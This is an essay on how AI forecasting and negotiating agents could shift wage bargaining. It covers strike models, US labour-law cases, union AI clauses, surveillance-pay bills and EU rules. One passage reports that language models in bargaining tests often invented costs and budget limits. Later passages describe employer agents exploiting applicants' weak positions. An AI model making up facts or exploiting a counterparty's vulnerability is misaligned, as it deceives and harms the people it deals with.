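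Instead of striking, union members can keep working under the expired contract and do no more than it requires, which Cramton and Tracy call a holdout. If the old wage is $66,000, *v* is $80,000 and the slowdown costs the company 5% of *v*, the model gives a new wage of $68,000. Monitoring software that helped managers cut the loss to 2.5% would reduce the new wage to $67,000. An employer could therefore gain in wage talks from surveillance even if it never used the data to calculate an offer.

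### What better forecasts would change

A company might use AI to forecast its own profits. Suppose that at first both sides know only that *v* averages $80,000. Neither has information the other lacks, so they settle at $70,000 without a strike. If the company then buys a system that predicts *v* exactly, and the union still knows only that it lies between $70,000 and $90,000, the bottom row of the table applies. Strikes become more likely, workers' average income falls by $1,930, and the company's average gain falls by $690. These figures exclude any benefit from the forecast's other uses, such as planning production.

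The company would do better on average if it could prove its figures to the union. But a company that learns it is worth $88,000 per worker has a reason to withhold that figure, because it would pay about $71,500 under the union's first demand and $74,000 if the union knew it. For the same reason, a union's forecasts are valuable to both sides. A union agent that studied the company's accounts, orders and competitors could narrow the range from the bottom row to the top row, which would shorten the strike at a $79,000 company by about four months.

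The employer could instead forecast how little the workers would accept. This doesn't help it in the basic model, where both sides already know what strikers can earn. In practice, a union may know much better than the employer how long its members can hold out. Suppose *v* is $80,000 and members could earn either $55,000 or $65,000 during a strike. With full information, the wage would be $67,500 in the first case and $72,500 in the second. A union in the weaker position would want to appear to be in the stronger one, and an employer that could tell the difference would have less reason to endure a strike to learn which union it faces. Its forecast would probably shorten strikes and lower pay for the workers with the fewest alternatives.

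AI could also change the cost of a strike. A company that can keep selling from its warehouse has less reason to settle early, so strikes last longer. The effect on the wage is small, because both sides look ahead to when the inventory runs out. Cramton and Tracy give an example in which inventory lasts 30 days of a three-year contract, and the period after it runs out has 97% of the weight in setting the wage. Better planning that stretched the inventory to 60 days would lower that weight only to about 94%. Software that could do the strikers' work throughout a strike would weaken the union much more.

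The models have different implications for what would happen if agents could exchange offers in seconds. Hart (1989), in *Bargaining and Strikes*, starts from the finding that secrecy about profits does not by itself explain long strikes when the two sides can make offers very often and can't commit themselves. Hart gets long strikes by assuming a short delay between offers and a company whose profits fall after a certain point in the strike. Fast agents might therefore shorten strikes in Hart's model. They would make no difference in Cramton and Tracy's model, because the company chooses to wait, however quickly it could reply. The effect of fast agents thus depends on whether a company can refuse to answer for weeks when its agent could answer at once, and a human board can surely tell its agent to stay silent.

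### What strike records show

Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, compared several kinds of model, including ones in which each side waits for the other to give in, with the record of US and Canadian strikes. The main difficulty in any such test is measuring what a union did not know.

Tracy's *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes* examined major US contract negotiations from 1973 to 1977. Cramton and Tracy explain that the study measured uncertainty about a company's profits by the volatility of its share price, assuming that investors and union negotiators were equally uncertain. Companies with more volatile share prices had more and longer strikes. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility added 8 days to strikes, which lasted 50 days on average.

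This fits the table, but later results support the theory less well. Cramton and Tracy found the same link between volatility and disputes from 1970 to 1981 but no link from 1982 to 1989, possibly because employers became more willing to replace strikers after President Reagan fired the air traffic controllers in 1981. In Japan, disputes were less common in industries with more industry-specific uncertainty. Companies with volatile shares may also differ from other companies in other ways, and none of these studies measured how well either side could forecast.

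The evidence on wages is mixed too. If long strikes reveal that a company is in poor financial shape, wages should fall as strikes go on. One US study found a drop of about 3% for every 100 days, while a Canadian study found none. Cramton and Tracy don't consider this a good test, because wages would rise with the length of a strike if the union were the side with private information.

Bans on replacement workers give some idea of what would happen if AI could do strikers' jobs. Three Canadian provinces have banned employers from hiring temporary replacements. One study of contracts from 1967 to 1993 found that strikes were 24 days longer and wages 4.4% higher under the bans, though both estimates are imprecise. Another study, of manufacturing contracts from 1965 to 1985, found no clear effect of Quebec's ban on strike length or wages. If the first study's estimates are right, an employer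 that gained a cheap substitute for strikers would get shorter strikes and lower wage settlements.

### The duty to bargain and to back up a claim

The National Labor Relations Act requires most private employers in the United States and the unions that represent their workers to bargain with each other in good faith. Both sides must meet at reasonable times and negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions with a real intention to reach agreement. The act does not oblige either side to accept a proposal or make a concession, so an employer may bargain hard and use better analysis than the union has.

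An employer may have to share some of its information with the union. In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), a union had asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company offered 2.5 cents and said that anything more would put it out of business, but it refused to let an accountant examine its books for the union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, found that this was bad faith. The Supreme Court upheld that finding, reasoning that a claim important enough to make in bargaining is important enough to need some proof.

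In the strike model, the Truitt rule lets a poor company prove its position with its accounts instead of a strike. But the rule applies only when an employer says it cannot pay. Later rulings let a company withhold its accounts if it says that it is unwilling to pay more, or that a raise would make it less competitive. A rich company that never says it cannot pay can therefore leave the union in the bottom row of the table.

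The distinction between being unable and being unwilling to pay matters when a language model writes its own arguments, because models in the bargaining tests described earlier often invented costs and budget limits. If an employer's agent told a union "we cannot afford more than $67,000," the employer could be obliged to open its accounts, which would reveal a false claim. A careful employer would have its agent say only that the company is willing to pay $67,000. A job applicant negotiating alone has no comparable protection against the same false claim.

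*Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979) limits what information a union can demand. The company had used psychological aptitude tests to fill jobs at a power plant and rejected every applicant from the union. The union filed a grievance and asked for the test questions, the answer sheets and each applicant's score by name. The company offered to release the scores of applicants who consented. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the company did not have to release named scores without consent or give the tests directly to the union, because a leak would make the tests useless.

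An employer could make similar arguments about a pay-setting algorithm. Its vendor would want to keep the formula secret, and the data might include private facts about individual workers. The ruling would not automatically defeat a union's request, because the Court weighed the company's reasons against the union's need and the company had offered a compromise. A neutral expert might examine the algorithm, or the employer might supply its inputs and results without names. Unions have a strong claim to their own members' pay data but a much weaker claim to a forecast of the lowest wage they would accept, because the law generally lets each side keep its bargaining strategy private.

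### General Electric's one fair offer

General Electric tried to replace haggling with research long before AI. After a damaging strike in 1946, GE executive Lemuel Boulware developed a method that became known as Boulwarism. The company asked its local managers what employees wanted, studied the cost of each benefit and what other firms paid, and worked out a single offer that it considered fair. It then promoted the offer to employees much as it marketed its products. GE said it would change the offer if the union produced new facts, but would not raise it because of a strike threat.

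There is a reasonable case for the method. Ordinary haggling rewards a company for starting too low and a union for starting too high, and both waste time moving toward the middle. If the research was sound, GE's workers got a decent offer at once.

In 1960 the International Union of Electrical Workers struck General Electric (GE) over its offer, then gave in after about three weeks. The labor board ruled in 1964 that GE had bargained in bad faith, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1969. GE had withheld cost information the union needed, presented an insurance plan as not open to bargaining, and tried to bypass the national union by dealing with its local branches. In its publicity, GE had also told employees so often that the offer would not change that it could hardly change it without losing face.

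The court objected to GE combining take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with a public stance that left the company unable to change its position. Schelling showed that this kind of commitment could win a better price. The court expressly did not forbid employers to make their best offer first or to communicate with employees.

Suppose an employer's agent analyzes the company's orders, local salaries and the finances of the union's members, and computes a final offer of $67,200. The courts have not ruled on such an agent, but the GE case suggests which facts would matter. The calculation itself would probably be lawful, since the court did not condemn GE for its research. If the employer explained the offer, answered requests for data and gave its managers authority to reconsider it, holding firm at $67,200 would look like ordinary hard bargaining.

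The employer would be at greater risk of a bad-faith finding if it had built its payroll system so that nobody at the table could approve more than $67,200. A fixed limit like this is a useful commitment when bargaining with an applicant, but an employer bargaining with a union is expected to send a negotiator who has the power to agree to something else. The risk would grow if the agent also wrote to all 500 workers, with a different argument for each, to persuade them that their union was wasting their time. Boulware needed newsletters and many supervisors to do this, but a language model could do it in an afternoon. The model could also easily go from informing workers to negotiating with them individually, which the law forbids when they have a union.

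An employer may benefit even from a clear violation of its duty to bargain in good faith. GE's workers waited nine years for the appeals court's ruling, and the usual remedy is an order to bargain properly, without damages for the raise workers might have won. If good-faith talks reach a genuine deadlock, an employer can usually put its last offer into effect. An agent that answered every union proposal but conceded almost nothing could therefore be more useful to an employer than one that announced a final offer on the first day.

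### The Kaiser Permanente agreement

The best-documented recent negotiation over AI was between Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer and hospital group, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its workers. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how 17 representatives from each side spent more than 150 hours on AI between May and August 2025. The researchers were allowed into the union side's private meetings but not management's, and Kochan had presented ideas on worker involvement to both sides beforehand.

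In small groups, the negotiators used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to summarize each side's interests and suggest principles for responsible AI use. They kept confidential information out of their prompts. We can learn little from this about talks in which each side has an agent working against the other, because these negotiators used AI as a shared note-taker.

The unions and management disagreed mainly about when workers should hear about a new system. The unions wanted a say from the moment managers defined the problem the system was meant to solve. Management objected that such decisions were scattered across the company and often confidential. The two sides settled on a task force with five members from each side and a larger role for the company's roughly 3,500 workplace teams.

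Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) requires the employer to tell the union, "per local practice", about new AI that will monitor productivity or performance. Disputes over this provision go through the procedures in local contracts. The task force may discuss AI in hiring, performance reviews and discipline, but it can only make recommendations. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the statement of shared values sets no clear, enforceable limits. It also does not address how Kaiser may use monitoring data to prepare for wage talks.

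In those wage talks, Kaiser offered 21.5% over four years in October 2025, and the unions struck for five days. In December, according to the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *We will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!*, management walked out of national bargaining, and the unions accused it of refusing to bargain in good faith. In January, one of the unions, UNAC/UHCP, which represents nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, began a longer strike. It lasted four weeks by the researchers' count, or five according to a Kaiser release quoted by Maui Now. In February and March, the unions accepted 21.5%.

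A worker who lost four weeks' pay gave up nearly 8% of a year's income, and the basic raise did not change. OFNHP (2026), another of the unions, told its members that Kaiser had also refused to backdate the raise in full to October 1. The pattern resembles the strike model, in which a company proves that its low offer is firm by enduring a strike. But the strikes may have won other terms or stopped Kaiser from offering less, and nobody outside the company knows what it could have paid. The AI agreement survived the dispute, and the parties attached it to each local contract.

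### How common AI clauses are

*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 US union members in early 2025. Thirty-eight percent said their contract had at least one clause on electronic monitoring or automated management, and 42% didn't know. The most common clause, which 23% reported, required the employer to notify workers before introducing such tools. Only 12% reported a right to correct the data.

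These figures reflect members' beliefs, some of which may be wrong. Members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier were the most likely to report a clause (51%, compared with 36% for contracts from 2024 or 2025), which is odd if unions have only recently taken up the subject. The share also varied widely among unions, from 17.4% in AFSCME, a union of public employees, to 54.5% in SEIU, a large service workers' union, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Appendix* (2026) to the survey.

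Members whose unions had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause. Hertel-Fernandez found the same difference where unions had invited members into the bargaining sessions, and both differences remained after adjusting for industry and union. A credible strike threat may help to win these clauses, or more determined unions may both prepare to strike and win more clauses. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won tighter limits on AI-generated performers in its latest contract without striking, although it had held a long strike over the previous one.

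Some unions have many such agreements. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has 85 to 90, according to its president in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). But nearly 90% of the US workforce has no union to negotiate one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief written with union-backed groups, cites this as a reason for Congress to make organizing and bargaining easier.

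Most of these clauses deal with AI used to monitor, manage or replace workers, but they could also affect a capability gap in wage talks. An employer barred from collecting certain data can't use it to predict how many workers would support a strike, and a union that receives the data can make its own forecasts. A duty to give notice has much less effect, because the employer can keep collecting the data once it has told the union.

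### Canadian employers say it is too soon

Canadian unions have lately had trouble getting any AI clauses at all. Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, describes talks at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, where the staff union proposed extending the contract's language on technological change to AI, creating a joint committee, and requiring the institute to disclose AI surveillance and have a person review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. The institute's vice-president replied that AI was changing too fast for the two sides to agree on wording. The union was unconvinced but dropped the proposals to avoid delaying a settlement. British Columbia's teachers asked only for a committee to discuss AI, but their employer would not talk about it, according to a union representative.

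The film industry gives some reason to doubt that it is too soon to put AI terms in contracts. A union of about 10,000 film and theater workers in the province has a contract that defines machine learning and generative AI, requires consultation before a tool is used, and protects workers from blame if a tool they were told to use breaks copyright law. Much of the wording comes from 2023 US film contracts. A union official told Phan Nay that it "definitely needs a revamp" but still works. Such language ages quickly, as employers say, but the parties can revise it each time they renew the contract, as they do with wages.

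In August 2026, a panel of arbitrators in Ontario rejected a request by the union OPSEU that hospitals give notice whenever they expected to use AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The decision applied to 14,000 staff in 57 hospitals. Hospital workers in Ontario may not strike, so when talks fail, arbitrators write the disputed terms of the contract, a process called interest arbitration. The panel held that the contract's existing article on technological change was already broad enough to cover AI-related changes.

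The ruling is only a partial defeat for the union. OPSEU can now quote the panel if a hospital claims that the article does not cover an AI system. But an article written for technological change may not apply to AI that changes nobody's duties, such as a system that estimates what the union would settle for. OPSEU would also have to discover the system before it could complain. Another union, CUPE, asks for more than notice, including a ban on emotion recognition and on any "human behaviour manipulation tool", a phrase that might cover an agent designed to wear down its counterparty.

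Employers in many European countries have a legal duty to consult workers about some new technology whether or not the contract mentions it.

### Grievances and arbitration

A worker or union that thinks the employer has broken the contract can file a grievance. If the two sides can't settle, an arbitrator usually decides. Workers without a union may go to court or an employment tribunal instead.

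Axios reports that unionized journalists at Politico forced management into arbitration over its use of AI. In 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union, finding that Politico had introduced AI tools without the notice and human oversight that the contract required. The journalists could enforce those requirements because their contract was specific, which is a good reason for unions to prefer clauses with deadlines to statements of values.

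People also use AI to prepare their cases, though examples are easier to find than reliable counts. In *Deysel v Electra Lift* (2025), a worker told Australia's Fair Work Commission that he had used ChatGPT to prepare a dismissal claim. He had filed it more than two years late, and the commission dismissed it. An AI tool that drafts a fluent complaint but doesn't mention the deadline may leave its user worse off than having no advice. Employers' use is harder to see, since a company's lawyer can catch the mistakes before anyone else reads them.

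The bonus dispute from the first section shows how much a capability gap could be worth here. The worker thinks she has an even chance of winning $10,000 at a hearing that would cost each side $2,000, so she would settle for anything above $3,000. Suppose the employer's system has analyzed the arbitrator's past rulings and correctly puts her chance at 80%. A hearing would then cost the employer $10,000 on average, including its own expenses. It can offer $4,000, and she will accept. If she had the same forecast, she would refuse anything below $6,000.

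Cheaper drafting can help workers. A claim for $10,000 with a 15% chance of success is worth $1,500 on average, so it isn't worth spending $2,000 to pursue. If AI cuts a worker's costs to $300, the claim is worth bringing, while the employer would still expect to lose $3,500 by fighting it. The worker could reasonably hold out for a settlement of $2,000. Some workers would get money for good claims they previously couldn't afford to pursue, but employers would also pay to settle some bad claims.

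Arbitrators have also begun to use AI, so far mainly outside labor disputes. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. A human arbitrator reviews each decision. Earlier that year, a consumer in a dispute with the video game company Valve asked a US court to throw out an award, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. If AI arbitrators spread to employment cases, a party with access to the same model could test hundreds of versions of its argument before the hearing and submit the one that won most often. An employer with many similar disputes would have more reason to pay for this than a worker with one, although a union could do it for all its members. Researchers have not yet compared the results of grievances in which one side had better AI than the other.

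## Laws on automated pay-setting

In May 2026 Colorado's legislature passed a bill that would have stopped employers from using personal data to tailor pay offers, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2. The US state laws that did pass mostly either require employers to disclose the software they use or restrict its use in firing people. European rules cover pay more extensively. None of these measures limits how well an employer's agent may bargain.

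### What Colorado's bill would have banned

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* defines surveillance data broadly. The term covers anything an employer learns by observing a worker or drawing inferences about her, if it relates to her personal characteristics, online behavior or biometrics (physical identifiers such as fingerprints). Purchased data and publicly available information also count. Online behavior includes "financial circumstances" inferred by electronic observation. An employer could not avoid the bill's ban by profiling groups instead of individuals.

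Colorado's vetoed bill HB26-1210 defined software as a "price or wage setting algorithm" if it analyzed surveillance data and was a "substantial factor" in the pay offered, meaning more than a trivial or incidental one. The bill would have barred employers from using such an algorithm, or its output, to determine a wage, so a manager who copied the software's figure into an offer letter would also have broken the rule. Shortly before the veto, the lawyer Kilgarriff (2026) pointed out in *Colorado HB26-1210* that the bill did not ban differences in pay as such.

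The definition of a wage includes bonuses, commissions and any task assignments that directly affect earnings. A gig platform that sent the worst trips to drivers who rarely refuse would therefore have counted as setting their wages.

Employers could still have paid individuals differently if they relied only on data directly related to seniority or to the tasks they hired the worker for, including performance and new business. They would have had to explain in plain language, before hiring, what data the algorithm used and how, and to prove that they met these conditions. With that explanation, an employer could have paid a salesperson a bonus for bringing in new clients, but it could not have paid her a smaller one because she had taken out a loan, even if it disclosed the reason.

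Companies using these algorithms would also have had to publish procedures for keeping the data accurate, telling workers how the data affected particular wages, and letting them challenge errors. The employee in the earlier example, who lost $75 a week to automatic lunch deductions, could have used those procedures to dispute her time records, though they would have helped her less if the records were accurate and the pay formula was harsh.

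The bill covered employees and contractors, but not public-sector workers. It also exempted decisions not to hire someone new. It would have barred an employer from using data about an applicant's debts to offer her lower pay, but not from using the same data to reject her.

A violation would have been a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law. The attorney general could have enforced the ban and written detailed rules, and workers could have sued.

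### Two low offers under the bill

Suppose the worker in the running example would normally get an offer of $66,000. The employer buys her browsing history, and its software infers from searches for payday loans that she needs money quickly and cuts the offer to $62,000. TSS Colorado's *Surveillance data, arbitration bills that worried business get axe from Polis* reports that the bill's backers gave almost this example, apparently as a warning without evidence of how often it happens.

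The bill would have banned this offer because the employer bought the data and used it to infer something about her finances, a $4,000 cut is more than incidental, and her debts have nothing to do with seniority or the job. Detecting the violation would have been harder, since an employer willing to break the ban might also leave the browsing data out of its disclosures. She would probably have needed the attorney general to inspect the system.

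She also might not count as a worker, because the bill defines a worker as a person "performing work" and she has only applied. But the bill requires disclosure before hiring and separately exempts decisions not to hire, and neither provision would make much sense if applicants had no protection.

Suppose instead that the employer has no data on her debts, but has an agent that haggles well. The agent knows the pay range for the job and has instructions to settle as low as it can. She asks for $70,000, and the agent bargains her down to $65,000. That is $5,000 below an even split of the surplus, a bigger shortfall than the $4,000 cut in the other case. The bill would probably still have allowed it, provided that the agent used only facts about the job and what she chose to tell it.

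This distinction is hard to maintain with a language model. An agent that reads her messages might infer that she would take $62,000 because she replies within minutes and apologizes for asking. The bill's definition of online behavior covers preferences inferred through electronic observation. Read literally, it could have banned an agent from making this ordinary negotiating inference while leaving a human recruiter free to make it. The attorney general might have resolved this in the detailed rules.

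A driver's record of accepting low offers helps predict the lowest pay she will take. A platform could have argued that this record was performance data, which the bill allowed platforms to use if they disclosed it. The better reading is that it was not, because the record measures what pay she will tolerate rather than how well she drives. Whether platforms could use such records to set pay, the practice that most worries critics of gig pay, would have depended on how a court interpreted the term performance data.

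### The veto and the complaint about breadth

The bill passed the Senate 19 to 15 and the House, in its final form, 41 to 23, but the governor vetoed it, so there is no law to challenge in court. It would have taken effect on August 12, 2026. A note in the official summary, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), describes the bill "as enacted", but the history on the same page records the veto. Javier Mabrey, a sponsor, promised to bring the bill back next session, according to Common Dreams.

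Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) quotes the governor's objection that the bill would "capture any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount". That objection is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which excludes incidental factors. Polis also objected that the bill would punish companies for lowering prices as well as raising them.

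The US Chamber of Commerce had asked for the veto in a letter by its technology policy director, *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (Richards, 2026). Richards argued that the bill defined surveillance data so broadly that businesses could not tell what was legal, and that private lawsuits would punish technical mistakes instead of targeting bad actors. The privacy group EPIC, which had testified for the bill, replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill's exemptions for discounts were carefully drafted.

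Most of this dispute was about shoppers, but the complaint that the bill was too broad is at least as strong for wages. The bill expressly let prices move with supply and demand but had no matching exception for pay. A ride app that pays more when few drivers are nearby has to observe where its drivers are, so it would have had to argue that their location is directly related to the task.

The ban would also have prohibited some offers that help workers. Suppose software notices that an underpaid engineer has been browsing job sites, and her employer offers her another $5,000 to stay. She gains, but the raise is based on surveillance data. In the earlier wage model, too, rough predictions helped applicants and only finer ones hurt them. A total ban prevents both, but it may well be worth losing the helpful offers, since employers control the software and have little reason to stop at a rough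 prediction.

### What other states did

The New York State Senate's *S. 9132* (2026) would have barred combining pay-setting algorithms with personal or behavioral data, a category that includes a person's "vulnerabilities". It would have exempted any algorithm whose inputs are limited to job requirements, performance, qualifications, labor market conditions and the local cost of living. Customer reviews would not have counted as performance.

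The bill would also have been tougher on employers in court. A worker could have sued for the larger of her actual loss or $3,000, and for triple damages if the violation was willful. The employer would have had to show that any difference in pay came only from lawful factors. But Legilist's *S 9132* (2026) records no action after the bill went to committee in February, and the legislative session ended in early June, so the bill apparently never reached a vote.

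New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would bar businesses from using personal data to set individual prices for consumers. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026 to act on it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). New Jersey enacted a ban on surveillance pricing in July, but ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) describes it as a law about what customers pay. Shoppers may be easier to protect than workers because almost every voter shops.

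California's equivalent bill passed both houses in different versions. It failed because the Assembly did not hold its final vote before the session ended on August 31, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*. The state did enact SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people and requires a person to corroborate decisions based mainly on them.

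SB 947 does little about pay offers, and lawmakers narrowed it as they amended it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they replaced "worker" with "employee", dropped the rules on deactivating platform accounts, and removed a worker's right to sue for damages. Employees will get a description of the data used in a dismissal instead of a copy. The penalty is $500 per violation.

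Another new California law, which may matter more in a negotiation, bans employers from using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). An employer's agent could violate it by trying to detect anxiety in an employee's voice while discussing a raise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have given public-sector unions 45 days' notice before an employer bought or introduced AI affecting their members.

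### Notice in place of a ban

Polis cited another Colorado law, SB 26-189, as sufficient protection against abuse. It replaces the state's 2024 AI law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) explains that the law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people. Employers must tell applicants and employees that they use such technology and explain any adverse outcome. The new law drops the 2024 law's requirement to assess systems for discriminatory results.

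Colorado's HB26-1210 would have made the cut in the worker's offer from $66,000 to $62,000 illegal. SB 26-189 mainly gives her information, and she may not get the part she needs. A rejected applicant knows the outcome was adverse, but someone with a job offer may not know that it could have been higher, and the employer might not regard a low offer as adverse.

Connecticut's new law requires employers that use hiring technology after October 1, 2027, to tell applicants which kinds of personal data the technology uses. An applicant who learns that an employer considers her credit history could at least ask why, or apply elsewhere if she has other options. Like Colorado's law, Connecticut's does not require an audit for bias.

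Notice requirements cost little, do not restrict useful software, and may embarrass employers into dropping the worst practices. But a worker who learns that the employer has a good estimate of her reservation wage still does not know what the employer would pay. A posted pay range gives her a better idea. Colorado requires one in job ads, and the EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by June 2026, requires employers to give applicants the starting pay or range and bars them from asking about past pay. Neither measure mentions negotiating agents, but both reduce the advantage of an employer that has one.

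### International rules for platform work

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where governments, employers and unions set labor standards, adopted a treaty on gig work. The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention* (2026) applies to platforms that use automated decision-making to organize or facilitate paid work. According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026), it covers both employees and self-employed people, whether they work online or in person. It does not cover an ordinary company negotiating a salary with an applicant.

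*ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* (Garcia, 2026) notes that the treaty includes principles on pay transparency and algorithmic management. Countries must ratify it and write it into their own laws, so its adoption alone does not change drivers' pay. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, points out that the treaty does not presume that platform workers are employees. Governments must instead ensure that workers are classified correctly, based mainly on the facts of how they work and how platforms pay them.

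The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a platform controls and directs her work. The platform then has to prove that she is not. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive binds governments, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce it directly against a private platform.

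Platforms in the EU must tell workers about automated systems that affect their earnings, including the price of individual tasks. They must disclose the main factors these systems use, the weight of each, and how a worker's own data or behavior affects the result. From an honest disclosure, drivers should be able to learn whether accepting low offers brings them more low offers, which the British trip records could not show.

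The directive still allows platforms to personalize pay, but it limits the data they may use. They may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while she is neither working nor offering to work, or try to predict whether she will exercise rights such as collective bargaining. A platform that inferred her debts from off-duty browsing would therefore probably break the rules, but one that noticed she takes every low-paid trip in the last week of the month might not.

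### European rules for all employers

Two broader EU laws also apply to employers that are not platforms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires a legal basis and a specific purpose for using personal data. An employer that bought data about an applicant's debts to offer her a lower salary would have trouble justifying that use. Article 15 gives her the right to see the data a company holds about her. The British drivers got their records through the UK version of the law.

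Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it, or if the worker explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. A fully automated price for a courier's next job is more likely to be covered than a salary that a recruiter reviews, but Article 22 can sometimes apply even when a recruiter approves the salary. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a recommended wage.

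The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, which most naturally includes pay. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system, and must arrange human oversight of it. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so whether they bind employers yet depends on whether the delay was adopted.

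Other parts of the act apply more directly to the negotiation itself. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that exploit someone's social or economic situation to distort her behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. A low offer to someone in debt exploits her situation in the everyday sense, but accepting it may be rational, so a court might find that her behavior was not distorted. The act also requires chatbots to be recognizable as AI, a duty it set to begin in August 2026. Applicants should then know when they are negotiating with an employer's AI agent.

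The Commission announced in December 2025 that it would propose a Quality Jobs Act by the end of 2026. The act would cover algorithmic management, among other subjects, and could extend some of platform workers' protections to other employees. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on any proposal, which usually takes more than a year, so it creates no rights yet.

### Bargaining power that data rules leave alone

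The main objection from the workers' side is that all these measures regulate information without changing bargaining power. In the earlier wage model, even a perfectly enforced ban on predicting the lowest wages applicants would accept would leave the employer with twice the applicants' average gain, because it could still make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Changing that split would require something other than a data rule, such as a union, a rival employer or a higher minimum wage.

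A data rule also would not make Uber pay for waiting time, which accounts for most of the fall in British drivers' hourly earnings. The EU directive's presumption of employment may therefore raise drivers' pay more than its rules on algorithms, since employees can claim a minimum wage and bargain collectively more easily.

This is a reason to keep data rules and add other protections. A worker with few alternatives loses the most from accurate prediction and is also the least able to win a better offer alone.

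These laws don't cover several kinds of capability gap. An employer may use the best available model against an applicant who has a poor one or none. It may learn from thousands of past negotiations how to time its concessions, as long as it doesn't use forbidden data to tailor them. It may also post a wage and refuse to read counteroffers. If a worker's own AI adviser gives her a lower salary target because she is a woman, rules on the employer's algorithm don't apply to the company that supplied the advice. They also don't protect a small restaurant owner when a prospective manager has a much better agent.

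A right to expert help comes closest to remedying unequal skill. Under the Platform Work Directive, workers' representatives can bring in an expert of their choice to examine changes to automated systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the reasonable cost. German works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's staff, can also call in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. Both rights belong to representatives, so a person negotiating her own salary must find and pay for her own help.

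## What fair conduct would require of a negotiating agent

No law limits how well an employer's agent may bargain against an applicant who has no help. How the agent treats her therefore depends largely on the employer's instructions and on the rules the agent's developer trained it to follow. Some think the agent owes the applicant only what the law requires. Others think it also owes her honesty and should not exploit her weaknesses. A third group doubts that any rule of conduct is enough, because an agent that bargains better will still win even if it is truthful. They would rather make the two sides more equal.

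Suppose an employer's agent has permission to pay up to $80,000. Other firms pay between $66,000 and $74,000 for the same job, but the agent infers that the applicant would take $55,000. If she accepts $56,000, she gains $1,000 and the employer gains $24,000. She might accept so little because she doesn't know what other firms pay, or because she knows but can't afford to wait for their offers. A published pay range would help her in the first case but not in the second.

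### Owing only what the law demands

An employer that pays for an agent expects it to seek a low wage, as a client expects a lawyer to press a claim. If the agent also protected the applicant's interests, the employer could not tell how much of the employer's money the agent had given away.

Bargaining customs also weaken the charge of deceit. The law professor James J. White argued in *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980) that misleading the other side about one's true settling point is the essence of negotiation. Experienced negotiators expect this and discount what they hear. White also pointed out that negotiators talk in private and that a settlement prevents the trial at which a lie might come out. If nobody can enforce a rule of truthfulness, it mainly puts honest negotiators at a disadvantage.

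There is also a democratic argument against training a model never to offer less than the market rate. The developer would be setting a wage policy for every employer that used the model, without answering to voters as a legislature does when it raises the minimum wage.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer examined a harder puzzle in *Exploitation* (1996). The employer has no duty to hire this applicant, and she would rather have the job at $56,000 than be rejected, so it seems odd that hiring her at that salary wrongs her. A rule against such offers could even leave her without the job.

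Employers would still have to answer for what their agents tell people. The ordinary law of fraud and contract already applies to companies that use agents. Anthropic wrote after Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", which is fair as a description of laws written specifically for agents. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

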